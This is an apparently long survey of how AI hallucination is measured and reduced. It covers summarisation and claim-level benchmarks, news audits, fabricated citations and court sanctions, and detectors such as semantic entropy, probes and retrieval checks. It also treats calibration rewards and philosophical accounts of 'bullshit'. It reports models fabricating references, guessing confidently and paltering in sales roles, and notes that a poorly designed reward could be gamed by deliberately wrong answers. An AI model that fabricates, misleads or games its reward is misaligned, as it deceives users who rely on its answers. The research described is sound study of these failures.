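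The company Vectara asks models to summarise shorter documents and uses a trained detector to find summaries that conflict with their source. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries with such a conflict. Vectara separately reports how often the model produced a summary at all. The same model could easily have a hallucination rate of 5% on this test and 50% on AA-Omniscience.

Both tests measure faithfulness, not factuality, so a summary that repeats the document's mistakes passes. A good summary of one article also doesn't guarantee good work on a large file. Version 1.1 of the Harvey LAB-AA test, which Artificial Analysis runs, gives AI agents 120 legal tasks and checks the finished work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This standard is much stricter than a percentage of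 correct sentences and closer to how a court would treat a brief.

### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of claims, so grading the whole text as right or wrong doesn't tell us much. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used software to split model-written biographies into short factual claims and check each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the LongFact prompts, which cover many more subjects, and used a language model to check the claims through web search.

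The share of supported claims favours short answers. A response with 10 claims, all supported, scores 100%, while one with 90 supported claims out of 100 scores only 90%. Wei and colleagues therefore combined precision P, the share of claims that are supported, with a form of recall R, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1:

> F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With a target of K = 64 claims, the short response has a recall of 10/64, or 0.16, and an overall score of 0.27. The long response reaches the target and scores 0.95. Choosing K therefore means assuming how many claims a reader wants. A person who asked for one date would prefer the short response, despite its lower score.

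The measured hallucination rate depends as much on the unit of counting as on the target. Aigazine, reporting on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, gives two rates for each of three models. OpenAI used prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access checked the responses.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
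| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Even at a rate of 0.8% per claim, errors add up over a response. If they were independent, a response with seven claims would have a 5.5% chance (1 − 0.992⁷) of containing at least one. This is only a rough guide, because real errors tend to cluster as later text builds on earlier mistakes. The table also shows that progress isn't steady, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

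### Controlled worlds

When a test asks about the real world, models may have memorised the answers, and the reference answers may be wrong or out of date. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by asking about small artificial worlds whose complete state is known. The main environment is a grid of rooms containing objects, doors, fire, floods and pressure plates. The model receives a description of what an agent in the grid has observed, then answers one of 839 questions about it. Software grades each answer. Two other environments use chess positions and records of coding agents working at a command line.

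The error rates in the grid depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Question type | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Report something in the current observation | 0.4% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| Memory | Keep track of things over several observations | 5.9% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Causal | Work out the result of an action or event | 25.3% | 20.1% | 47.4% |
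| Uncertainty | Recognise when the observations don't settle the answer | 0.1% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| Compound | Combine evidence from several places | 2.7% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| All questions | | 5.0% | 5.9% | 9.3% |

Frontier models almost never misreport what is directly in front of them, but they often fail to predict what will happen next. Kimi K2.6 had an overall error rate of only 9.3% but got nearly half the causal questions wrong. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When Opus 4.6 reasoned before answering, its perception error rate fell to 1.7%, but its causal error rate rose to 25.2%.

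Some of the harder levels contain notice boards that contradict what the agent has observed. Under the instructions, direct observation takes priority in these conflicts, but the models consistently relied on the boards. The input format also affected error rates. GPT-4o mini, an older model, was wrong 19% of the time when given a list of objects and 40% of the time when given a map drawn in text characters.

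Liu and colleagues' broad definition counts a wrong prediction about a flood as a hallucination. Many people would call it a reasoning error, and on that view the grid results suggest that frontier models hallucinate very little about simple observations. The command-line results, from 529 questions about records of up to 60,000 characters, are less reassuring because the models also had trouble abstaining at the right times. A model that detects missing evidence in a tidy grid may still miss it in a long, messy log.

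### Audits of news and public information

Benchmarks leave out much of chatbot use, including web search, news that changes daily, and questions with no single short answer. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest audit of news answers. In 2025, journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of more than 3,000 responses had at least one significant issue.

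The 45% counts responses with at least one problem of any kind, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as a claim without a proper source, which affected 31% of responses. Factual inaccuracy affected 20%, and missing context 14%. These add up to more than 45% because some responses had more than one problem. The 20% is the closest to a rate of hallucination as most researchers define it, although it would also include outdated facts.

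An earlier BBC round, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers. It covered only English and BBC journalism, so the fall to 45% in the later round doesn't measure progress. The full EBU and BBC report makes a fairer comparison, using only the BBC data from both rounds, and finds some improvement but still many errors. All these results are for 2025 assistants.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits chatbots using prompts about claims already proved false, so its error rates should be higher than those for ordinary news questions. In its 2024 audit, the chatbots often declined to answer. A year later, they answered every prompt and were wrong 35% of the time. Web search probably caused this change, since it gives a chatbot something to say about almost any recent event, whether or not the pages it finds are reliable.

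The 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first from a benchmark run by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The fact checkers assessed the responses by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

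Many of the chatbots' answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. Such an answer is true only for some readers, and a grader with a single reference answer could easily miss the problem. Because the audit had only 22 questions, it is better for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how often they occur.

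Asking the same question every day also shows that a chatbot can get it wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, which a single test would miss. The Open Data Institute, which tests chatbots' answers about British public services, also found high levels of inconsistency. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The leading model scored 92.4%. This standard is strict when each question is repeated many times, because a model with a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 90% chance of doing so a hundred times in a row.

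### Invented references

References are easier to check than most claims, because you can look up whether the cited work exists. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then looked up all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors, such as a wrong date or volume.

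Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate for GPT-4o, which invented 35 of 176 references in reviews of mental health research. The rate was 6% for depression, which is heavily studied, and close to 30% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which have smaller literatures. This fits the idea that models invent more when they have less training text on a subject. Someone who tests a chatbot on a famous subject will therefore overestimate its reliability.

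Those models are now old, and a current chatbot with web search can look up a reference before giving it, but invented references still reach readers. A public tracker cited in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court sanctioned lawyers more than $110,000 for citing 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

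The court count shows that lawyers regularly file references without looking them up. It isn't a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Wider use, better detection by judges and more thorough tracking would all raise the count even if models invented fewer references.

### Whether more capable models abstain better

More capable models know more, so they have to guess less often, but it is less clear whether they are better at declining questions they can't answer. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, general ability predicted hallucination poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%, far below GPT-5's 81%. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, had a better net score than several newer models that did better on general tests.

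Some model upgrades in 2026 increased both knowledge and guessing. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same pattern in Fable 5.1. It gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Fable 5, so the net score stayed level.

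A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is bad at judging when to answer. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question and estimates that chance correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model should answer everything, for an average of 60 points per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate would still be 100%, because every question it didn't get right would be a wrong answer rather than an abstention. The rate counts a wrong answer the same whether the model had good reason to answer or was guessing wildly.

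A very low hallucination rate doesn't prove good judgment either, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. In August 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. That model is small enough to run on a phone and is unlikely to answer many expert-level questions correctly.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the best evidence that a model can combine broad knowledge with restraint. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 4% for it, and according to Voss it has the lowest rate of any model that gets at least 45% of the questions right. So it answers at most about 2% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score because it answers more questions correctly and the test deducts only one point per error. If the test deducted four points, Fable 5.2 would score about 31 (79 − 48)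 and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 36 (45 − 9). Gemini 4 Carbon would therefore be the better choice where a wrong answer is that much worse than no answer.

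## Ways to detect and reduce hallucination, and which errors they reach

Developers can try to catch wrong answers after the model has produced them, give the model better information, or train it differently. Each approach relies on a sign that tends to separate wrong answers from right ones, so it misses errors without that sign.

| Method | What goes in | What the software computes | What comes out | Errors it tends to miss |
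|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | One question, asked several times | How far the answers differ in meaning | A suspicion score | A wrong answer that the model gives every time |
| Probes | A model's internal activations | A weighted sum, with weights learned from graded answers | The probability that an answer is wrong | Errors unlike those in the training examples |
| Retrieval | The question and fetched documents | A new answer | An answer, often with citations | Errors from wrong or misread documents |
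| Claim checking | The claims in an answer, and a source | Whether the source supports each claim | A label for each claim | False claims that match a faulty source |
| Calibration training | Questions with known answers | A reward for being right and for accurate confidence | A model that states its confidence | Overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks |

Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

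### Sampling several answers

If a model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer each time it is asked, and its answers should vary if it is guessing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives the example of asking for the capital of France three times. "Paris, Paris, Paris" suggests knowledge, while "Naples, Rome, Berlin" suggests a guess.

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, which makes it difficult to measure how much a model's answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. Their software samples about ten answers and uses a second model to check whether the answers in each pair imply each other. If both do, they go into the same cluster. The software then computes the entropy of the clusters, a standard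 measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and the software samples ten answers. Six mean 1847, three mean 1851 and one means 1862. The cluster shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

> −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed in meaning. A program that compared only wording would also report 2.30 for ten differently worded sentences, even if they all gave the same year. The developer picks a threshold above which the system warns the user or abstains. A fuller version weights the clusters by the model's token probabilities, but simply counting the answers in each cluster works about as well and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

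Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and 2023 models such as Llama 2. A trained classifier and entropy computed without clustering each scored 0.69. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

Clustering can also cause false alarms. One model sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" as the date when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Both are right, but the software put them in separate clusters and flagged the answer.

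### Errors that a model repeats every time

If a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia, the semantic entropy is zero whether it answers "Sydney" every time or "Canberra" every time. Sampling measures whether the model's answers agree, so it doesn't distinguish a fact from a falsehood that the model has learned equally firmly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with systematic errors.

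Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats across samples. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Scores can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little, which gives them higher entropy than wrong answers that don't vary.

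Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones, while a larger model makes 10 of each. A perfect disagreement detector would catch 75% of the small model's errors but only 50% of the larger model's.

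A second model can help detect the errors a model repeats, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer and combined signals from inside both models. This improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test, and the best results came when the second model was larger and from a different family.

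Two research groups use "confabulation" in nearly opposite senses. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for an error that no rewording corrects. An error can still fit both definitions. For example, a model that has never seen someone's birthday may guess a different date each time and never be right.

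### Reading internal activations

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether an answer is wrong. To build one, researchers collect hidden states for answers that people have already graded, then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. A standard formula converts the sum into a probability that the answer is wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains probes to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state, so the software doesn't need to generate ten answers.

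Most probes use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so they don't work on commercial models whose internals are private. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid this limitation by having a separate open model, the observer, read the source passages, the question and the finished answer. The probe averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens and estimates whether the passages support the answer. They trained the probe on 15,090 human-annotated responses from the RAGTruth collection and tested it on 2,700 others from the same collection. Its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 across four different observers.

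They also asked the same observer models directly whether any part of the answer lacked support, and those verdicts scored only 0.42 to 0.73. The models' hidden states contained information about the error that their verdicts didn't reflect.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got much worse results on RAGTruth. All 22 detectors they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The difference may come from the amount of training data. They trained on about 400 RAGTruth responses, after setting aside a fifth of their 500 for testing. One of their probes used 49,164 numbers per response on the main model, so it could easily have memorised so few examples. Rathmayr and colleagues had nearly 40 times as many examples and also compressed the hidden states to 512 numbers to prevent memorisation. Their result shows that probes can work on RAGTruth, though it took thousands of annotated responses.

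Hussain and Kantarcioglu's criticism of other benchmarks is more persuasive. In four of their six test collections, the prompt contained the text of both a right and a wrong answer. On one of these, a simple program that compared the wording, with no access to any model, had an AUROC of 0.98, so high scores on such collections don't prove that a detector has found a sign of hallucination inside the model. On HaluBench, where models wrote their answers freely, two probes trained on graded answers reached about 0.91, while methods that learned without such grades were close to chance.

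### Whether detectors work in other domains

A probe trained on one kind of question may fail on another. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on individual neurons in five small models and tested them across six domains, from trivia and law to moral judgement and code. The average AUROC was 0.78 within a domain and 0.56 in a new one. Some of the drop may come from comparing very different kinds of mistake. For example, the study counts mislabelling the mood of a financial news item as a hallucination, though few people would call it one.

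Detectors transfer better between similar tasks. Tan and colleagues trained probes on trivia and tested them on school science, and vice versa. Averaged over their four models, AUROC fell by about 0.02 for errors that vary and 0.06 for self-consistent ones. Simhi and colleagues found a loss of less than 5% when they kept the subject the same and changed only the type of prompt that had led the model into error. Rathmayr and colleagues found a drop of about 0.02 when they left one model's answers out of the training data.

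A change in where the text comes from can affect a probe more than a change in subject. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a probe direction learned from prepared pairs of right and wrong answers scored 0.94 on such pairs but 0.48 on text the model had generated itself. The paper also finds that a simple probe needs few examples to adapt to new data, so a developer may be able to repair the probe with some graded answers from the real application.

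Methods that need no training can fail in new settings too. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four very small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). Three of the six, including semantic entropy, tended to rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. The best method, asking the model to evaluate its own answer, scored only 0.69. Developers can't assume that a published score will apply to their own model.

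### Retrieval and its failures

Retrieval can supply a missing fact, while detectors can only flag an error. For example, if a search finds a page with a bridge's opening date, the model can cite that page instead of relying on what it learned in training.

This can go wrong in several ways even when the answer comes with a real link. The search may return a page about a different bridge with the same name. It may return the right page, but the model may give the year construction began. The model may also produce a date from its training and attach a link to a page that mentions the bridge but gives no date.

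Models add unsupported material even when they are given the right passages. In RAGTruth, 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contained some, and the rate exceeded 50% for weaker models. Newer models still struggle on harder questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, so the rate should be lower in ordinary conversations. The models often cited material that didn't support what they had written.

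*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports two earlier findings about citations. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) found, in the internals of a model that uses retrieval, that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A well-formed citation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the source.

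A claim without a good citation may still have support elsewhere. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared each claim first with the citation right after it, then with the answer's other citations, and finally with search results the answer didn't cite. A substantial share of claims had support only in uncited results, and others had none in any page the search returned. In ChatGPT, claims supported only by uncited results were nearly as accurate as those with a supporting citation beside them. The problem with these claims is that readers can't easily check them.

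### Checking citations and claims

The simplest citation check is whether the cited work exists, which software can do well by looking up the title and authors. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that software judged 50.3% of 331,809 citations generated by language models to be invalid. The researchers then checked 400 accepted and 400 rejected citations by hand. All the accepted works were real, and 392 of the rejected ones were fabricated. The other eight included web pages and poorly indexed works.

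Checking whether a real source supports a claim is harder than checking that the source exists. A second model usually does this. As in FActScore, it checks one claim at a time, but it compares each claim with the page cited for it and labels whether the page supports the claim.

The test instructions in *FaithLens* (2025) give the checker a claim and a document. The checker must reason step by step, cite the relevant passage, and answer "Attributable", "Not Attributable" or "Contradictory". A claim is attributable if the document states or strongly implies it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses similar labels for long research reports and calculates two scores. Citation faithfulness is the share of linked claims that are supported, and groundedness is the share of all claims that are supported. If a report makes 40 claims, links 20 of them and has support for 18 of those 20, its citation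 faithfulness is 90% but its groundedness is only 45%. Citation faithfulness can therefore be high even when half the claims have no link.

The checker can also make mistakes. To save money, the pipeline in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* has a small model summarise each web page first, so the sentence that supports or contradicts the claim may never reach the checker. A checker may also accept a source as support just because it covers the same topic as the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) examines this problem in law, where a judgment can concern the same subject as a lawyer's claim without supporting it. It cites a 2026 benchmark on which even checkers with search tools did worst on wrong page references and misrepresented content.

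### Training a model to state its confidence

Instead of checking answers afterwards, developers can make the training reward depend on the model's stated confidence as well as on whether the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

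> R = z − (q − z)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

> p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores highest on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 95% scores 0.24. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

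The reward needs both parts. If training used only the squared error, the model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The choice of penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty, the 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average even with the right confidence, which is less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer at 0%.

This reward doesn't teach the model to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, honestly marked "10%", still earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than zero. The user sees that marked guess unless the application replaces guesses below a chosen confidence threshold with "I don't know".

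Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training left a calibration error of 0.37, or 37 percentage points. Training with their reward cut the error to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21. This is a large improvement, but confidence that is off by 21 points on average can still mislead people badly.

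*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a later method, trains the model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises a right answer if the two confidence figures differ, and a wrong answer if confidence in the reasoning was high. Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects, had a calibration error of 0.48 with ordinary training, 0.22 with Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.17 with the new reward. The new reward also lost less accuracy than the earlier one. On mathematics, a Llama model scored 59.5% with ordinary training, 52.1% with the earlier reward and 56.7% with the new one.

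Better calibration doesn't always help a user find the wrong answers. Outside mathematics, the calibration error of Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.50 to 0.16, but its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.54. The model had mostly become less confident overall and was little better than before at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Fourteen methods re-tested

Most of these studies count all errors together. Kim and colleagues instead re-tested 14 published methods separately on semantic illusions, which at least one rewording of the question corrects, and on confabulations, which no rewording corrects. They again used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and gave the methods only the original questions, not the rewordings or the labels.

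The table gives average results for the methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty. The first figure in each cell uses labels from tests in which the model had no permission to say "I don't know", and the second uses labels from tests in which it had permission. Kim and colleagues label the "Expressed doubt" category UNK.

| Type of error | Suspicion score (0 to 1) | Errors missed | Flagged errors corrected |
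|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 0.43 / 0.42 | 36% / 36% | 30% / 30% |
| Confabulation | 0.54 / 0.42 | 34% / 50% | 4% / 2% |
| Expressed doubt | 0.61 / 0.57 | 23% / 31% | 0% / 0.4% |

The largest difference is in correction. These methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but almost no confabulations. This makes sense, because a method that only rearranges what the model has stored can't supply a fact that isn't there. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, which is far better but still low for methods meant to provide the missing fact. Only three methods were of this kind, and one edits facts stored in the model instead of searching for documents, so the 20% isn't an estimate for a modern chatbot with web search.

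Kim and colleagues argue that the gap isn't just a result of defining a confabulation as an error that rewording can't fix, since it also appears for methods that don't use rewording, such as those that change how the model picks tokens. The weak results for outside knowledge support them, because the definition doesn't rule out correcting a confabulation with a document.

Detectors gave their highest scores to errors labelled as expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because they don't consider such errors hallucinations, and a detector can score well on a benchmark by flagging them. The result is less clearly bad for users, because the model may still have stated an error with this label confidently, and a warning would then be useful.

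Few confabulations remained once the model could answer "I don't know", and on average detectors missed half of those that remained. This average is rough because results varied widely between methods. Still, the errors that a model makes without expressing uncertainty, however the question is worded, seem to be the hardest to catch.

The best signal also depended on the type of error. Detectors based on the model's wording or stated confidence did best on expressed doubt and worst on confabulations, which contain no words of doubt. Methods that compare several answers were best at correcting semantic illusions. Internal activations were the best uncertainty signal for confabulations. Tan and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their probes did much better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors. Both studies used fairly small open models, and neither shows how well internal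 signals would work in the largest commercial ones.

### The costs of checking

Sampling takes a lot of computation because the model has to write each answer several times. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. Their own probe takes 60 to 200 milliseconds per response on a data-centre processor. Calibration training also adds computation to each answer, because the model writes about its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues' model used an average of 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 after ordinary training. Without the written analysis it used 113, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Cherif cut the computation needed for detection by a factor of about 1.7 by choosing a more or less demanding detector for each input.

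Detectors also flag right answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a detector flags 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the system withholds every flagged answer, it removes 7 wrong answers and 18 right ones. The error rate among the remaining 75 answers falls from 10% to 4%, but most of the withheld answers were right. This detector's F1 score, which combines the share of wrong answers it flags with the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 0.40. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe scored about the same on the two models they tested that hallucinated in roughly 10% of responses.

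The trade-off is better when errors are common. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested reduced Grok 4's wrong answers by 32 per 100 difficult questions and its right answers by 13. The right threshold, like the right penalty for wrong answers, depends on how much harm an error would do.

Finally, a check can make the remaining errors look safer than they are. In the example, three of the 75 answers that pass are still wrong, and users have less reason to check them if the application marks all 75 as "verified". The label also misstates what the software tested. Low semantic entropy means only that the model repeated itself, and a working link means only that a page exists. An application could instead report the specific result, for example "the model gave the same answer ten times" or "the cited page exists, but nobody has checked that it supports this claim".

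## What makes fluent text empty, and how it is measured

Methods for detecting hallucination check for false or unsupported claims, so they find little to check in an answer that claims almost nothing, such as the ninety words about cooking pasta at altitude. Researchers have to define what is wrong with such an answer before they can detect it. Philosophers have mostly studied the problem under the name "bullshit", and researchers who study writing under the name "slop", but neither term means quite the same as empty text.

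### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical meaning in a 1986 essay, *On Bullshit*. A bullshitter cares only what impression a statement makes, not whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. A student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound well informed is bullshitting, even if some of the sentences happen to be right. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's remark that "bullshit need not be false". On this account, the student hides the fact that they are only pretending to report knowledge.

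In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea of bullshit to ChatGPT. They objected to "hallucination" because it suggests a system that tries to represent the world and sometimes misperceives it. They argued that a language model produces text that looks right, and that its true and false answers come from the same process. They distinguished hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They concluded that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, its design suggests that it aims to sound human rather than to be accurate.

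One objection to calling ChatGPT a bullshitter is that only something capable of caring about truth can be indifferent to it. A rock, for example, doesn't care about truth, but we don't call it a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues consider this example and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. That difference doesn't show that ChatGPT has an attitude to truth.

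*The Polite Liar* (2025) removes the attitude from the definition and uses the phrase "bullshit without bullshitter". Under this definition, a process produces bullshit if it generates assertions and is rewarded for how convincing they appear, regardless of their accuracy. This answers the objection, but whether the label applies now depends on how the model was trained. If developers reward a model for mathematical results that a program has checked, the process is not indifferent to accuracy, at least in mathematics.

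### Judging the output

In *Output first*, a set of slides for a talk, Wyatt proposes judging the text and setting the speaker aside. The proposal builds on three objections that Gunkel and Coghlan raised in 2025 against Hicks and colleagues. First, models trained for correctness do seem to track truth, so indifference to truth can't explain the bad answers they still give. Second, comparing a model to a human bullshitter treats the model too much like a person. Third, if the process that produces the output makes it bullshit, then everything a model writes is bullshit, including its good answers.

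Wyatt illustrates the last objection with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a theory of truth, none of which exists, and most people would call this list bullshit. They would not say the same of the other case, in which Claude reviews a draft article and identifies real flaws that its author had missed.

Wyatt starts from Florian Cova's account, on which an assertion is bullshit if it seems to contribute something interesting to an inquiry but a minimally competent person who looked closely would find much less in it. Cova's example is a waiter in Nice who describes sardines in oil as the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". An experienced diner could guess what the description refers to, so it isn't random, but there is far less to it than a visitor would think.

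By Wyatt's own, simpler definition, an assertion is bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry but it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. An assertion is more likely to be bullshit if it is trivial, vague, irrelevant, inaccurate or fabricated.

| Account | True but useless answer from a chatbot | Invented reference from a chatbot | Accurate and useful review from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
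| Frankfurt | Only if the chatbot is indifferent and hides it | Only if the chatbot is indifferent and hides it | Only if the chatbot is indifferent and hides it |
| Hicks and colleagues | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| Cova | Bullshit, if it looks informative at first | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Wyatt | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit |

Only Cova's and Wyatt's accounts count true but useless text as bullshit because it is useless. Frankfurt's would not cover a sincere writer who cares about accuracy but pads every paragraph. Wyatt's is the closest to a definition of empty text, and it rightly makes emptiness depend on the question. For example, the boiling point of water at altitude is useful to someone whose pasta is undercooked but not to someone choosing a sauce. However, Wyatt's account also covers hallucinations and would count an honest, well-researched mistake as bullshit,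 which seems harsh. Cova's is less strict because it depends only on what a competent person could easily find out.

### Four forms of "machine bullshit"

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned Frankfurt's idea into something they could count. They sorted misleading or empty text into four forms. The examples come from GPT-4o mini.

| Form | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
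| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive wording without substance | A red car "combines style, charm, and adventure" |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | A fund has shown strong returns in the past, with no mention of its high risks |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | Studies suggest that a product "may" help in "some" cases |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | A drone system greatly reduces delivery times |

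Only empty rhetoric is empty by definition. Weasel words can also be empty if they leave nothing a reader could act on. The statement about the fund's returns misleads because it has a lot of content. The claim about the drones may simply be a hallucination.

To measure how often the forms occur, Liang and colleagues wrote BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios that combines 100 assistant roles with four versions of the background information and six kinds of question. The background mentions a strength, mentions a weakness, leaves a key feature open or is absent. The questions range from a request for an overview to a leading question such as "I'm assuming the risks aren't really a concern, right?" Another model, o3-mini, judged whether each response contained each form.

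Many of these roles involve selling something, such as a used car whose engine misfires. A high score therefore partly reflects how closely the model follows its role, and the rates don't apply when someone asks a chatbot a neutral question.

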